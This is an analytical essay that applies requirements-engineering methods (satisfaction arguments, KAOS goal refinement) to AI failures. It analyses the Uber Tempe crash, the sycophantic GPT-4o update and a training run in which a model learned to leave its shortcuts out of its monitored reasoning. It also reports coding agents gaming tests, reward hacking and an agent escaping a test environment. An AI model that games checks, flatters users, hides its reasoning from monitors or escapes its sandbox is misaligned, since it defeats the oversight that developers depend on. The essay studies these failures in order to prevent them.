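Every goal in the formula belongs to a stakeholder. A later version by Jureta and others covers systems that switch between configurations when they detect that they are not meeting their requirements, but it also includes only stakeholders' goals. Another method, Tropos, breaks stakeholders' goals down and assigns them to software agents, so the agents' goals agree with the stakeholders' goals if the designers do this correctly. Kaindl and Ferdigg expect a superintelligence to form new goals while it is running. They call for a theory that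 includes both the stakeholders' goals and the system's own goals and requires them to agree, but they do not provide one.

A machine's goals are evidence about how it will behave in situations that nobody has tested. The two coding agents had identical records until the tax rate changed, but an analyst who knew each agent's goals could have predicted which one would fail. A defender of the original framework could reply that goals are irrelevant because they are hidden from the world, like the sensor data in the patient monitor's memory, and a machine that meets S in every situation does its part whatever its goals are. This would be convincing if anyone could check every situation.

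### Translating AI safety's terms

Rudner and Toner distinguish three levels of specification. The ideal specification is what the designer wants, the design specification is the objective the designer builds in, and the revealed specification is what the system does in use. Alexander (2018), in the mailing-list post *AI and safety*, credits the distinction between "ideal" and "revealed" to DeepMind's safety blog and points out that the gap between them also occurs outside machine learning.

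In Rudner and Toner's example, a designer wants a robot to move a mug within a certain time without breaking the mug or anything else. The design specification could reward the robot for keeping its distance from other objects and penalise it for being slow or putting the mug in the wrong place. That objective doesn't penalise breaking the mug, so a robot that quickly drops the mug on the right spot would score well.

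Outer alignment and inner alignment refer to the steps between levels. Outer alignment means the training objective captures what people want, and inner alignment means the trained model aims at that objective. Gossman and Kannan (2023), in *A Systems Theoretic Perspective of the Outer Alignment Problem*, treat checking inner alignment as verification (did we build the system correctly?) and checking outer alignment as validation (did we build the right system?). They borrow the example of a cleaning robot rewarded for the volume of dirt it picks up. If the robot dumps the dirt out and cleans it up again, that is an outer alignment failure.

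*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes giving AI systems mathematical safety guarantees. It uses "safety specification" to mean a description of which effects on the outside world are acceptable.

| AI safety term | Nearest equivalent | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal specification | Requirement (R) | It is the designer's wish, and users or bystanders may want something else |
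| Design specification | Training objective | It scores behaviour and does not state what the machine must do |
| Revealed specification | Deployed behaviour | It covers only what people have observed so far |
| Outer alignment | The steps from R to the training objective | It does not separate false assumptions from bad reasoning |
| Inner alignment | The step from training objective to policy | Verification compares a program with S, and the objective is not S |
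| Reward misspecification: the reward favours unwanted behaviour | A faulty step from behaviour specification to training objective | The cause may be a false assumption, such as that the tests capture the need |
| Goal misgeneralisation: a policy that did well in training capably pursues a different goal in new conditions | A program that does not meet S | No programmer made an error, and the reward may have been correct |
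| World model (in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*) | Domain assumptions (D) | It also describes how the AI system affects the world |
| Safety specification (same source) | Requirement (R) | It covers safety only, and R includes usefulness |

None of Rudner and Toner's three levels corresponds to S, because their scheme goes straight from what the designer wants to what the designer builds in, with no separate statement of how the machine should behave. If a coding agent deletes tests, the scheme shows that the objective was a poor proxy, but not whether the developers forgot to prohibit tampering or prohibited it and then wrote a reward that did not reflect the rule.

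Gossman and Kannan also use "inner alignment" more broadly than usual. They count a cleaning robot that cannot find any dirt as an inner alignment failure. That robot does fail verification, but it may have the right goal and be bad at achieving it. The distinction matters because the dirty floor left by an incompetent robot is easy to notice, but a capable system with the wrong goal can pass every check until conditions change.

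Goal misgeneralisation can also look like a false domain assumption. The agent that restored the old tax rate had never seen an out-of-date test, so an analyst could blame the assumption that practice tasks resemble real work. The analyst could also say that the agent violated the behaviour specification, which required it to do what the user asked. Both statements are true, but they lead to different repairs. Correcting the assumption means including faulty tests in the practice tasks. To catch the violation, developers need a way to find out which of the two policies the training produced before the agent reaches the shop.

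## Three AI failures traced to their origins

The three failures are a test car that killed a pedestrian, a chatbot that flattered its users and a model that stopped mentioning its shortcuts. They have little in common technically, but all three are documented well enough for an analyst to write out R, D and S for each and look for the part that failed. In each case, there is also a serious argument that the failure originated somewhere else.

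### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system, and an operator sat at the wheel to take over when necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash from the car's data and video in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

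The machine here is the driving system. It shares with the world the signals from its radar, cameras and laser sensors, and the controls for steering and braking. The Board's description of the design suggests an argument along these lines:

- **R:** the car does not hit people on the road.
- **D1:** people on foot cross only at marked crossings.
- **D2:** the operator watches the road and takes over if the system fails to cope.
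- **S:** the system classifies each object it detects, predicts the object's path from its type and past movement, and steers or brakes to avoid it. In an emergency it waits one second, then brakes hard only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounds an alert and slows down gradually.

The failure occurred at step D1. The Board found that the design did not account for pedestrians outside crossings, so the system would not predict that someone in the middle of a block was crossing the street. Radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 110 metres away and travelling at 44 miles an hour. It could have stopped in less than half that distance.

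| Seconds before impact | Classification | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other object | Stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other object | Stationary, or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

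Each time the classification changed, the system stopped using Herzberg's earlier positions to predict where she was going, so it never predicted that she would cross the road. It detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, then began the one-second wait that Uber had added because false alarms could make the car brake hard unnecessarily. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour.

The Board emphasised D2. It gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she had been looking at her phone. It also found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. A good argument for this attribution is that people expect an unfinished driving system to have gaps like D1, and the operator is there to cover them.

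However, D2 was a weak assumption. It is an expectation, in van Lamsweerde's sense, and it required one person to stay alert for hours in a car that usually needed no help. Uber had removed the second person from its test cars a few months earlier. The Board listed Uber's poor oversight of operators and its inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors. Herzberg would probably have survived if either assumption had been true, so an engineer redesigning the car should start with D1 and a manager running the test programme with D2.

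Blaming the classifier is less convincing. The system never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian, which would violate S if S required correct labels. But a system that tracked her movement across the road could have predicted a collision whatever label it gave her. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its classification changes. When Uber ran the recorded sensor data through the new version, the software began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact.

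Uber also kept Volvo's emergency braking off while its own system was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the crash with the braking on. The car avoided the collision in 17 and slowed to under 10 miles an hour in the other three. As at Warsaw, engineers could have prevented the accident by changing parts of the design other than the one where the argument first failed.

### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

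On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI first changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, and then withdrew the update.

OpenAI published two explanations within about a week. The earlier one, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), blames too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A second post from OpenAI, on what its review had missed, goes into the training and testing. The argument can be set out like this:

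- **R:** people who use ChatGPT get help that is good for them, over months as well as in the moment.
- **D:** honest help is good for people, even when it is not what they hoped to hear.
- **S:** the model answers honestly and does not flatter. OpenAI's behaviour specification, the Model Spec, already told the model not to be sycophantic.

Nothing in the episode contradicts D, and S was sound in what it covered. The updated model did not meet S, so this failure has the fourth origin. The next step is to find out what went wrong in the training that produced the model.

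ChatGPT users can mark an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, citing OpenAI's second post, reports that the update added this feedback as a reward signal and that the changes weakened the primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The training objective therefore relied on the assumptions that a thumbs-up means an answer served the user and that the primary signal would still outweigh the new one wherever the two disagreed.

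The earlier post points to the first assumption, since people may approve of an answer that does them no good later. The second post points more to the balance between signals. If thumbs ratings are a poor proxy, developers need a better measure of what helps people in the long run, but if the balance was wrong, they could keep the ratings and give them less weight. To find out which explanation is right, OpenAI would need to compare training runs that differ in only one signal. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

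OpenAI had tested the update before release, and most of the results looked good. Its offline evaluations, which run the model on prepared prompts, showed no serious problems. In A/B tests, where some users get the new version and others keep the old one, the small number who tried the update seemed to like it. None of the evaluations used to decide on deployment tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, although they were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had to choose whether to hold back the update because of the testers' impressions, despite the good test results, and it decided to release it. ISPR's *Perils of presence* quotes OpenAI's description of this choice.

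Some observers therefore put the failure in the release decision. The software developer Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was going by automated evaluations and A/B tests instead of the testers' judgment. The newsletter Interconnects was more sympathetic. It estimated that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check before a release, and noted that models often seem odd during development and that relying on a hunch about one feels risky.

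The release decision explains how the fault reached the public, but the model would have violated S even if OpenAI had never released it. According to Interconnects, the A/B tests measured how long people used the model and how they rated its answers. Those ratings were the same proxy that the update had added to the reward. If people give a thumbs-up to flattery, training will produce more flattery and the A/B test will record an improvement. This would be like checking the patient monitor's sensor against its own reading. The expert testers were valuable because their judgement did not depend on user ratings.

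Before the update was released, OpenAI had written in its Model Spec that it did not want a sycophantic model. This is evidence against an objection a critic could raise, that OpenAI had the wrong requirement and in practice wanted a product people liked. If the critic were right, the A/B results would show that R held, and the later complaints would show that R was wrong. The Model Spec is weaker evidence about which goal mattered more to OpenAI on the day of the decision.

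### A penalty on written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers read it, or have another program read it, to find out how the model reached its answer. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a Google training run that accidentally penalised a model for what it wrote in its reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives more detail, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the relevant passage. The passage describes a small run that was not part of any production model, so the figures are not measurements of Gemini 4 Argon itself.

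An analyst needs to distinguish two machines in this case. One is the training software, which was meant to penalise reward hacking in the model's solutions without penalising the model for discussing it. But the penalty also affected the model's reasoning. This is an ordinary implementation error of the fourth origin, and the repair is to hide the reasoning from whatever applies the penalty.

The second machine is a monitor that reads a model's reasoning and looks for shortcuts. To this monitor, the model being watched is part of the world:

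- **R:** if the model takes a shortcut, its developers find out.
- **D:** a model that takes a shortcut mentions it in its reasoning.
- **S:** the monitor alerts the developers whenever the reasoning mentions a shortcut.

The slip in the training software made D false more often. At the start of the run, the model left 11.2% of its shortcuts out of its reasoning, so D was already false in those cases. By the end it left out 36.4%, so a monitor that met S perfectly would have missed more than a third of the shortcuts. The reasoning is a proxy, like the sound from the patient's chest, but here the training process had acted on the proxy directly.

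Someone who only searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have drawn the opposite conclusion, because the frequency of hacking-related terms fell by 61% during the run. Over the same period, solution features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. If those features fairly measure how often the model took shortcuts, it took 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number it mentioned fell from about 89 to 80, while the number it did not mention rose from 11 to 46.

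Google's model might have stopped mentioning shortcuts even without the slip. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports that training can make reasoning less candid even when the penalty depends only on the model's output. This can happen in two ways. First, a model trained to produce safe-looking answers may generalise and produce safe-looking reasoning too. Second, the answer follows from the reasoning, so if safe-looking reasoning tends to lead to safe-looking answers, rewarding the answers also reinforces that reasoning.

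Google's comparison run is evidence against that, because mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a similar run after the reasoning had been hidden from the penalty. The comparison comes close to changing only one factor, so it is good evidence that the slip caused the fall in mentions, and better evidence than exists for most failures. It is still a single comparison in a small run, and constant mentions do not rule out a smaller effect of penalising outputs, especially over longer training.

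OpenAI had already reported in 2025 that penalising a model for thinking about reward hacking does not stop all misbehaviour and can lead it to hide its intent, and had advised developers against putting strong pressure on written reasoning. The slip is therefore also evidence about how carefully developers check their training set-ups. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* draws that conclusion from similar slips at another company. Leveson's objection applies to AI training too, since correcting one penalty will not prevent the next mistake if nobody is responsible for checking which parts of a model's output each penalty depends on.

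Redwood Research also points out that such slips damage the evidence investigators use. If a model's reasoning is misleading, investigators may miss that it gamed a test or mistake deliberate misbehaviour for an honest error. Models later trained on that reasoning could inherit part of the problem.

### How accurately people and models attribute failures

In all three cases, investigators knew a lot about the system and had time to study it. Developers of AI agents have to explain far more failures, often from logs too long for anyone to read in full. Researchers have therefore tested how consistently people can label the causes of agent failures, and whether language models can do the labeling instead.

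In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied systems in which several language models work together in different roles. They read 150 logs and built a taxonomy called MAST, with 14 kinds of failure in three groups: faults in the system's design, poor coordination between agents, and inadequate checking of the result. In each round of labelling, annotators labelled a few logs independently, compared their answers and revised the definitions. Their final agreement was 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model using the same taxonomy matched the human labels with 94% accuracy and a kappa of 0.77.

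These figures show that trained people can apply the same labels consistently, but not that they can identify where a failure originated, because many of the labels describe what went wrong and not why. Two annotators can easily agree that an agent repeated a step or stopped too early, but they might disagree about whether the cause was the model, its instructions or a tool that returned nothing.

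*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents the Who and When benchmark, whose labels come closer to identifying a failure's origin. The benchmark contains failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. For each log, human annotators named the agent responsible and the decisive error, the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success. They discussed doubtful cases until they agreed. The best automated method for naming the agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best accuracy for finding the exact step was 14.2%.

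Whether an error counts as decisive depends on what would have happened if one step had been different. Annotators generally have to judge this from the log, since rerunning a long task with one step corrected is expensive and may go differently for unrelated reasons. Leyman could calculate where the Warsaw aircraft would have stopped because engineers understand the physics of braking, but nobody has comparable equations for a conversation between language models.

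Models have improved since then, but the logs have also become harder. In *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a test called MegaRCA-Mix from 50 failed runs on tasks such as programming, research and data analysis. The median log is 286,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), compared with 2,400 for the Who and When cases they used. Human annotators labelled each run with its first consequential error and the component at fault, which could be the model, the environment, the grader that scored the result, or the harness (the software that connects a model to its tools).

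Raj and colleagues then asked language models to act as judges and find the same errors. After the judge's first answer, they told it either to reconsider or to challenge its answer by looking for evidence it had not yet read. They call the second method continual search. The table gives the first score and the score after four turns. For MegaRCA-Mix, the score is F1, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1.

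| Test and judge | First answer | Reconsider | Continual search |
|---|---|---|---|
| MegaRCA-Mix, Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.471 | 0.479 | 0.608 |
| MegaRCA-Mix, GPT-5.5 | 0.356 | 0.569 | 0.569 |
| Who and When, Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.373 | 0.349 | 0.349 |
| Who and When, GPT-5.5 | 0.516 | 0.492 | 0.437 |

On long records, the judges often settled on a plausible explanation before reading everything. Opus 4.8 had looked at about 70% of the available types of evidence when it first answered, and 98.5% after continual search. The short Who and When logs left little more to read, and further questioning mostly led the judges to abandon correct answers. On MegaRCA-Mix, GPT-5.5 gained as much from reconsidering its answer as from continual search, so the evidence for an advantage there comes from one model and 50 cases. Raj and colleagues also found that continual search did better on two other sets of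 fairly long logs.

Majority voting did not help. On one of those other sets, a vote among four independent answers from Opus 4.8 scored 0.430, while a single answer scored 0.482. Several answers can give the same wrong cause if they miss the same evidence.

The errors also tended to be missed defects in the test itself. Some failures in MegaRCA-Mix came from such defects, such as a grader that checked for something the instructions had not asked for. Opus 4.8 identified only 5% of these in its first answers. One more turn of searching raised this to 50%, with no false reports. A specialised auditing program found 83%, but only about half of the defects it reported were real.

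In one failed run, a user asked an agent to schedule an event, invite a friend by email and adjust the plan if the friend replied. The agent waited for a reply, received none and stopped. The judge concluded from the agent's log that the agent had given up after about three seconds. The judge later found from a configuration file and a second log that three minutes had passed in the simulation and the environment had failed to deliver anything. It then blamed the environment instead of the model. In terms of the satisfaction argument, the judge had first reported that the machine violated the specification, S, when the problem was a false assumption about the world.

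Security investigators face the same difficulty. Raj and colleagues describe how an agent running on OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators examined more than 70,000 messages and files, and each time they went through the record, they found evidence they had missed before.

Even the correct answers depend partly on a convention. MegaRCA-Mix instructs its judges to attribute a failure to the environment, grader or tool if it really was faulty, even when the agent also handled it badly. In the case of the coding agent that restored the old sales tax, judges following this rule would blame only the out-of-date test, although the agent also violated its behaviour specification. The rule makes the labels consistent, which is useful for a benchmark, but it does so by choosing one of the possible origins in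 advance.

The four components also do not cover all five origins. A fault in the model corresponds roughly to a policy that does not meet S, and a broken environment to a false D. No component corresponds to a wrong requirement, because each benchmark task has a fixed requirement. A perfect score on MegaRCA-Mix would therefore be no evidence that a judge could settle a dispute over what ChatGPT's users needed.

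Raj and colleagues acknowledge that people find it hard to label such long records reliably and that some labels may be wrong. Many developers do not reveal their models' reasoning, so the real cause may be in a step that neither the annotators nor the judges could see. The Google run suggests that access to the reasoning would help less if training had made that reasoning less revealing.

### When the reward and the environment are both to blame

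Some disagreements between annotators would remain even with complete logs. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised the researchers who built or studied them. They put systems that gamed a training signal in one category and systems that broke the intended limits of their training environment in another, but they acknowledge that the line between a flawed reward and a flawed environment is fuzzy.

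One illustration is a household robot that is rewarded for reducing visible clutter and could learn to hide things in the wrong cupboards. The reward looks flawed because it measures visible clutter instead of tidiness, but it would work in a training environment with a camera inside every cupboard. Likewise, a coding agent that earns a point by deleting a failing test has exploited either a reward that relies on the tests or an environment that lets the agent edit them.

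The line is fuzzy because a reward function can score only what is measurable in the environment. For example, giving an agent one point for passing every test is reasonable only if the agent cannot change the tests. Adequacy likewise depends on S and D together, so it makes little sense to ask which of the two is inadequate alone.

It helps to name the assumption that connects the reward and the environment. In the coding example, the assumption is that the agent leaves the tests alone. Scoring with a hidden copy of the tests changes the reward, and making the test files read-only changes the environment, but both repairs protect this assumption. Two annotators who agree on the assumption could still choose different labels, and a benchmark would count one of them as wrong. Raj and colleagues suspect that overlapping categories lower their judges' scores in this way. If they are right, some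 of the measured errors are only disagreements about labels.

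## Breaking a goal into parts that someone can be responsible for

Goal refinement records designers' assumptions before a failure, so analysts have less to argue about afterwards. Engineers start from something people want and replace it with smaller goals and assumptions that together guarantee it. They keep breaking down the smaller goals until a single person, device or program can be responsible for each one. *Goal-directed requirements acquisition* (Dardenne, van Lamsweerde and Fickas, 1993) laid the foundations of KAOS ("Keep All Objectives Satisfied"), a method for doing this.

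### Goals and agents

In KAOS, a goal states what a system should achieve, and "system" includes people and devices as well as software. An agent is any active part of the system, such as a driver, a sensor or a program. Van Lamsweerde's *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* gives examples of goals at very different levels, from a railway serving more passengers to a cash machine keeping a card after three wrong passwords.

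Engineers arrange goals in a tree. In an AND-refinement, meeting all the subgoals is enough to meet the parent. For example, van Lamsweerde's *Risk-driven Engineering of Requirements for Dependable Systems* starts with the goal that an ambulance arrives within 14 minutes of an incident report. The service has to allocate an ambulance, the crew has to set out, and they have to reach the scene, all within the 14 minutes. In an OR-refinement, any one of the branches is enough. For instance, an automatic handbrake could release when the driver presses a button, when the driver gives a spoken command, or when the motor speeds up.

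Engineers find subgoals by asking how to achieve a goal, and parent goals by asking why anyone wants it. Asking why can also reveal missing goals. Van Lamsweerde's analysis of a San Francisco train control system began with a rule from the project documents that trains must not enter a closed gate on the track. The rule was meant to keep trains off switches set in the wrong position. That also requires the gate to be closed whenever the switch is in the wrong position, a goal that was missing from the initial list.

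### When a refinement is sound

Suppose engineers refine a goal G into subgoals G₁ to Gₙ, and Dom is what they know about the world. Van Lamsweerde gives three conditions for a correct refinement:

- **Completeness:** G₁, …, Gₙ, Dom ⊨ G. The subgoals and the domain properties together guarantee the parent.
- **Consistency:** G₁, …, Gₙ, Dom ⊭ false. They do not contradict each other.
- **Minimality:** without any one of the subgoals, the rest no longer guarantee G.

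The completeness condition is a satisfaction argument for one step of the tree. Engineers can chain these arguments from the bottom up to show that the smallest goals guarantee the top goal.

Another railway example shows how a refinement can be incomplete. The track is divided into blocks, and the parent goal is that a train on one block eventually reaches the next. The obvious subgoals are that the signal for the next block eventually changes to "go", and that a train on its block when the signal is at "go" eventually moves forward. Van Lamsweerde's *Requirements Engineering* shows a tool finding a counterexample, in which the train goes back to the previous block instead of waiting. The train is then not on its block when the signal changes, so neither subgoal requires it to move forward. The missing subgoal is that a train stays on its block until it enters the next one.

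Consistency is needed, as in Gunter and colleagues' framework, because impossible subgoals would otherwise pass the completeness test. Minimality keeps out unnecessary requirements. A rule requiring trains to sound a horn before moving may be sensible, but it doesn't help achieve this parent goal, so it needs a different justification.

All three conditions take Dom as given, so a sound refinement can still fail in use if something in Dom is false.

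### When to stop

Engineers stop refining a goal when they can assign it to one agent. If that agent is the software, KAOS calls the goal a requirement, although Jackson and Zave would put it in the specification (S). If the agent is a person or a device outside the software, KAOS calls the goal an expectation, which makes it part of D.

An agent assigned a goal must be able to meet it. Letier and van Lamsweerde's *Agent-Based Tactics for Goal-Oriented Requirements Elaboration* identifies five reasons why it might not be. The two most important here are that the agent cannot monitor a condition the goal depends on, or cannot control something the goal constrains. In a mine, for example, a pump controller can read a signal from a water sensor and set a switch. It cannot be responsible for running the motor whenever the water is high, because it cannot directly monitor the water or directly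 control the motor.

The controller could ensure the switch is on whenever the water is high by never turning it off. Letier and van Lamsweerde rule this out by requiring that the agent be able to meet the goal without restricting its behaviour more than necessary. The patient monitor whose buzzer never stops would also fail this requirement.

The other three reasons are:

- The goal depends on the future. A controller cannot open a crossing gate whenever no train is going to arrive in the next few minutes, because it does not know that yet.
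- Outside circumstances can make the goal impossible. A dispatcher cannot send a nearby ambulance if none is free.
- The goal has no deadline. An agent that has to do something "eventually" can postpone it forever, and at no point will anyone be able to show that it has failed.

Letier and van Lamsweerde prove that these five reasons cover every case, so engineers have a definite test for when to stop refining goals, though it can be hard to apply. Batista, Lima and Conte (2024), in *Teaching Requirements Engineering for AI*, taught KAOS to 34 undergraduates, who then used it on a description of an AI-based system. The researchers judged 88% of the students proficient, but students reported that it was hard to decide when to stop refining. The test requires knowing what each agent can monitor and control, which may not be settled this early.

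Passing the test also only shows that an agent could meet the goal. For example, a driver who can press a pedal at the right moment may not do it.

### Conditions the machine cannot observe or control

When a goal refers to something the machine cannot observe or cannot control, engineers can replace that thing with something the machine can observe or control. KAOS has a pattern for each of these two main cases, and both patterns start from a goal of the form "if A, then B".

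| Problem | New goal | Assumption that comes with it |
|---|---|---|
| The machine cannot observe A | If A′, then B | A′ is true exactly when A is true |
| The machine cannot control B | If A, then B′ | B′ is true exactly when B is true |

A′ and B′ are proxies. The patterns guarantee that the new goal and the assumption together entail the original goal, so engineers do not have to prove the entailment each time, but they still have to find out whether the assumption is true.

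Letier and van Lamsweerde apply the first pattern twice to a simplified version of the A320's reverse thrust. The autopilot cannot observe whether the plane is moving on the runway, so they replace that condition with the wheels turning. It cannot observe the wheels directly either, so they replace the second condition with a pulse from a sensor. The sensor can be responsible for sending a pulse exactly when the wheels turn, but no agent can ensure that the wheels turn exactly when the plane is moving on the runway, as the Warsaw accident showed. A goal tree can therefore contain assumptions that nobody can enforce, and an auditor should look for these first.

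### The automatic handbrake

Van Lamsweerde works through a longer chain of proxies for a handbrake that releases itself. The top goal is that the brake releases when, and only when, the driver wants to start:

HandbrakeReleased ↔ DriverWantsToStart

The symbol ↔ means that each side is true exactly when the other is. The software cannot observe what the driver wants, and it cannot move the brake except by sending a command. Van Lamsweerde's refinement connects the two through four assumptions:

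| Real condition | Proxy | Equivalence assumed |
|---|---|---|
| The driver wants to start | The driver presses the accelerator | AccelerationPedalPressed ↔ DriverWantsToStart |
| The driver presses the accelerator | The motor speeds up | MotorRaising ↔ AccelerationPedalPressed |
| The motor speeds up | A signal reads "up" | motor.Regime = 'up' ↔ MotorRaising |
| The brake releases | The software sets a command to "off" | handBrakeCtrl = 'off' ↔ HandbrakeReleased |

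The software is left with a specification that mentions only the signal and the command. It must set the command to "off" exactly when the signal reads "up".

The argument has to work in both directions. If the driver wants to start, they press the accelerator, the motor speeds up, the signal reads "up", the software sets the command to "off", and the brake releases. Conversely, if the brake has released, the command was "off", so the signal read "up", so the motor was speeding up, so the driver was pressing the accelerator and wanted to start. The first direction ensures that the driver can get going, and the second keeps the car from rolling away.

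The second direction fails when the air conditioning comes on, because this also makes the motor speed up. If this happens while a driver is waiting on a hill with the handbrake on, the signal correctly reads "up". The software then sets the command to "off", as specified, and the brake releases although nobody has touched the accelerator. Van Lamsweerde rates this as critical and very likely on hot summer days.

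Only one of the four equivalences, the one between the motor and the accelerator, is false, and only in one direction. Pressing the accelerator speeds up the motor, but the motor can also speed up for other reasons. Engineers would not discover this by testing whether the brake releases when drivers press the accelerator. The tree does not reveal it automatically either, but it gives engineers a specific statement to question, and obstacle analysis is a systematic way to question it.

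Van Lamsweerde suggests two kinds of repair. One is to release the brake only if the motor is speeding up and the air conditioning is not the cause. The rule can't just require the air conditioning to be off, because a driver who left it running could then not release the brake by pressing the accelerator. The software would also need a signal from the air conditioning, and engineers would have to assume that this signal is accurate.

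The other repair is to choose a different branch of the tree, such as a button or a spoken command. With a button, the argument no longer depends on the accelerator or the motor, so the air conditioning doesn't matter. But the driver must press the button exactly when they want to start, which loses some of the convenience of an automatic brake.

### What the tree records

The handbrake's designers could have gone straight from "the driver wants to start" to "the signal reads 'up'". Their software would have been the same, but after an accident an investigator would have had to guess what they believed about motors and pedals. The tree records each substitution separately, and KAOS lets engineers annotate a goal with its source and priority. If they also date every entry, investigators can see what the designers assumed at the time, which would help settle disputes like the one over Warsaw.

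A dated record is also useful when circumstances change. Suppose the manufacturer later puts the same controller into a hybrid car, whose engine can start by itself to charge the battery. The assumption that the motor speeds up only when the driver presses the accelerator is now false for a new reason. Van Lamsweerde points out that when an assumption stops being valid, the specifications linked to it have to change, and the tree shows which ones.

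Keeping such a record takes work. By 2008, according to van Lamsweerde, engineers had used KAOS in about 25 industrial projects. Seven of the models contained between 56 and 640 goals, and a medium-sized project took three to eight person-months. Most customers felt the method produced much better requirements documents. This is encouraging, but it is the developers' account of their customers' opinions, not a comparison with other methods.

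Most real proxies also don't satisfy the equivalences exactly. A sensor may be right 99% of the time, or respond half a second late. Engineers can write tolerances and delays into an assumption, but van Lamsweerde acknowledged that KAOS lacked a simple and precise way to handle goals that a system meets only in a certain percentage of cases.

### What refinement cannot settle

A sound refinement shows that the subgoals achieve the top goal, but gives no reason to want the top goal. Taken literally, the handbrake's top goal would put the brake on while a driver is travelling along a motorway, because that driver does not want to start. Van Lamsweerde presumably means the goal to apply only to a parked car, but checking the three soundness conditions would not reveal the mistake. Engineers can ask people why they want the goal, or show them scenarios that satisfy it, but only those people can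 say whether the result is what they need.

Goals can also conflict. *From Object Orientation to Goal Orientation* (van Lamsweerde and Letier, 2003) describes a nuclear plant system that injects coolant in an emergency. One goal is to inject coolant whenever the water pressure is low, and another is never to do so during normal start-up or cool-down. If the pressure is low during start-up, the system cannot meet both. KAOS has formal patterns for detecting such conflicts and proposing ways to resolve them. In this case, the engineers made an exception to the first goal for start-up and cool-down.

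The software could not apply the exception directly, because it could not observe which phase the plant was in. The engineers resolved the conflict by adding a proxy and two expectations. The proxy is a variable that records whether injection is overridden, and the expectations are that a human operator will press one button at the beginning of each phase covered by the exception and another at the end. The patterns could generate this solution, but deciding that injection should be overridden during start-up requires judgement about the plant.

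When people rank goals differently, there may be no resolution that they all accept. In 2001 van Lamsweerde called the choice between alternative refinements "by and large an open problem". One approach is to score each alternative on every goal and add up the weighted scores. Suppose the handbrake that responds to motor speed scores 9 for convenience and 4 for safety, and the one with a button scores 5 and 7. With equal weights, the motor-speed design scores higher, by 13 to 12. If safety counts double, the button design scores higher, by 19 to 17. Better measurements could make the scores more accurate, but somebody still has to decide how much weight to give safety.

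## Turning goals into rewards and constraints

The smallest goals in a goal tree are statements that are either true or false, such as "the car does not hit anyone". To train a system to meet these goals, developers have to turn them into scores and then decide how much weight to give each one. Goal refinement did not settle that weighting for the automatic handbrake.

Developers can also fail to preserve the tree's logic at this step. Even a sound AND-refinement guarantees the parent goal only if every subgoal holds. If developers score each subgoal and add up the scores, a system can fail one subgoal and make up the points on the others.

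### A price on collisions

The usual way to combine several objectives is a weighted sum:

reward = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Each r measures success on one objective, and each w is the weight that developers give it. Suppose they train a self-driving car with +1 for each kilometre driven and −100 for each collision. If the car has p collisions per kilometre on average, its expected reward per kilometre is

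1 − 100p

A parked car receives zero reward, so driving scores higher than parking unless the car crashes more than once per 100 kilometres. The goal was "no collisions", but under this reward 100 kilometres of driving offsets one collision.

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) applies this kind of calculation to published reward functions for self-driving cars. For each function, it estimates how far a car would have to travel between crashes for driving to earn more reward than staying parked. Even under the strictest function, driving would earn more for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the United States.

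Developers could raise the penalty to a million, which would make parking better than driving unless the car covers a million kilometres per crash. But a car that has just started learning may crash every few kilometres, and with a penalty that large it would learn to stay parked. *Reward (Mis)design* points out that the effective penalty would generally have to grow as the car improved, although a reward that defines the task should not depend on how well the car drives.

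*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also notes that a single collision penalty penalizes a slow bump as much as hitting pedestrians at high speed. Developers can make the penalty depend on the car's speed at impact, but a car that keeps narrowly missing people still scores as well as one that keeps its distance.

The price also affects how the car drives. Suppose training could produce any of these policies:

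| Policy | Distance per hour | Crashes | Reward per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parked | 0 km | None | 0 |
| Careful | 50 km | 1 per 10,000 hours | 49.99 |
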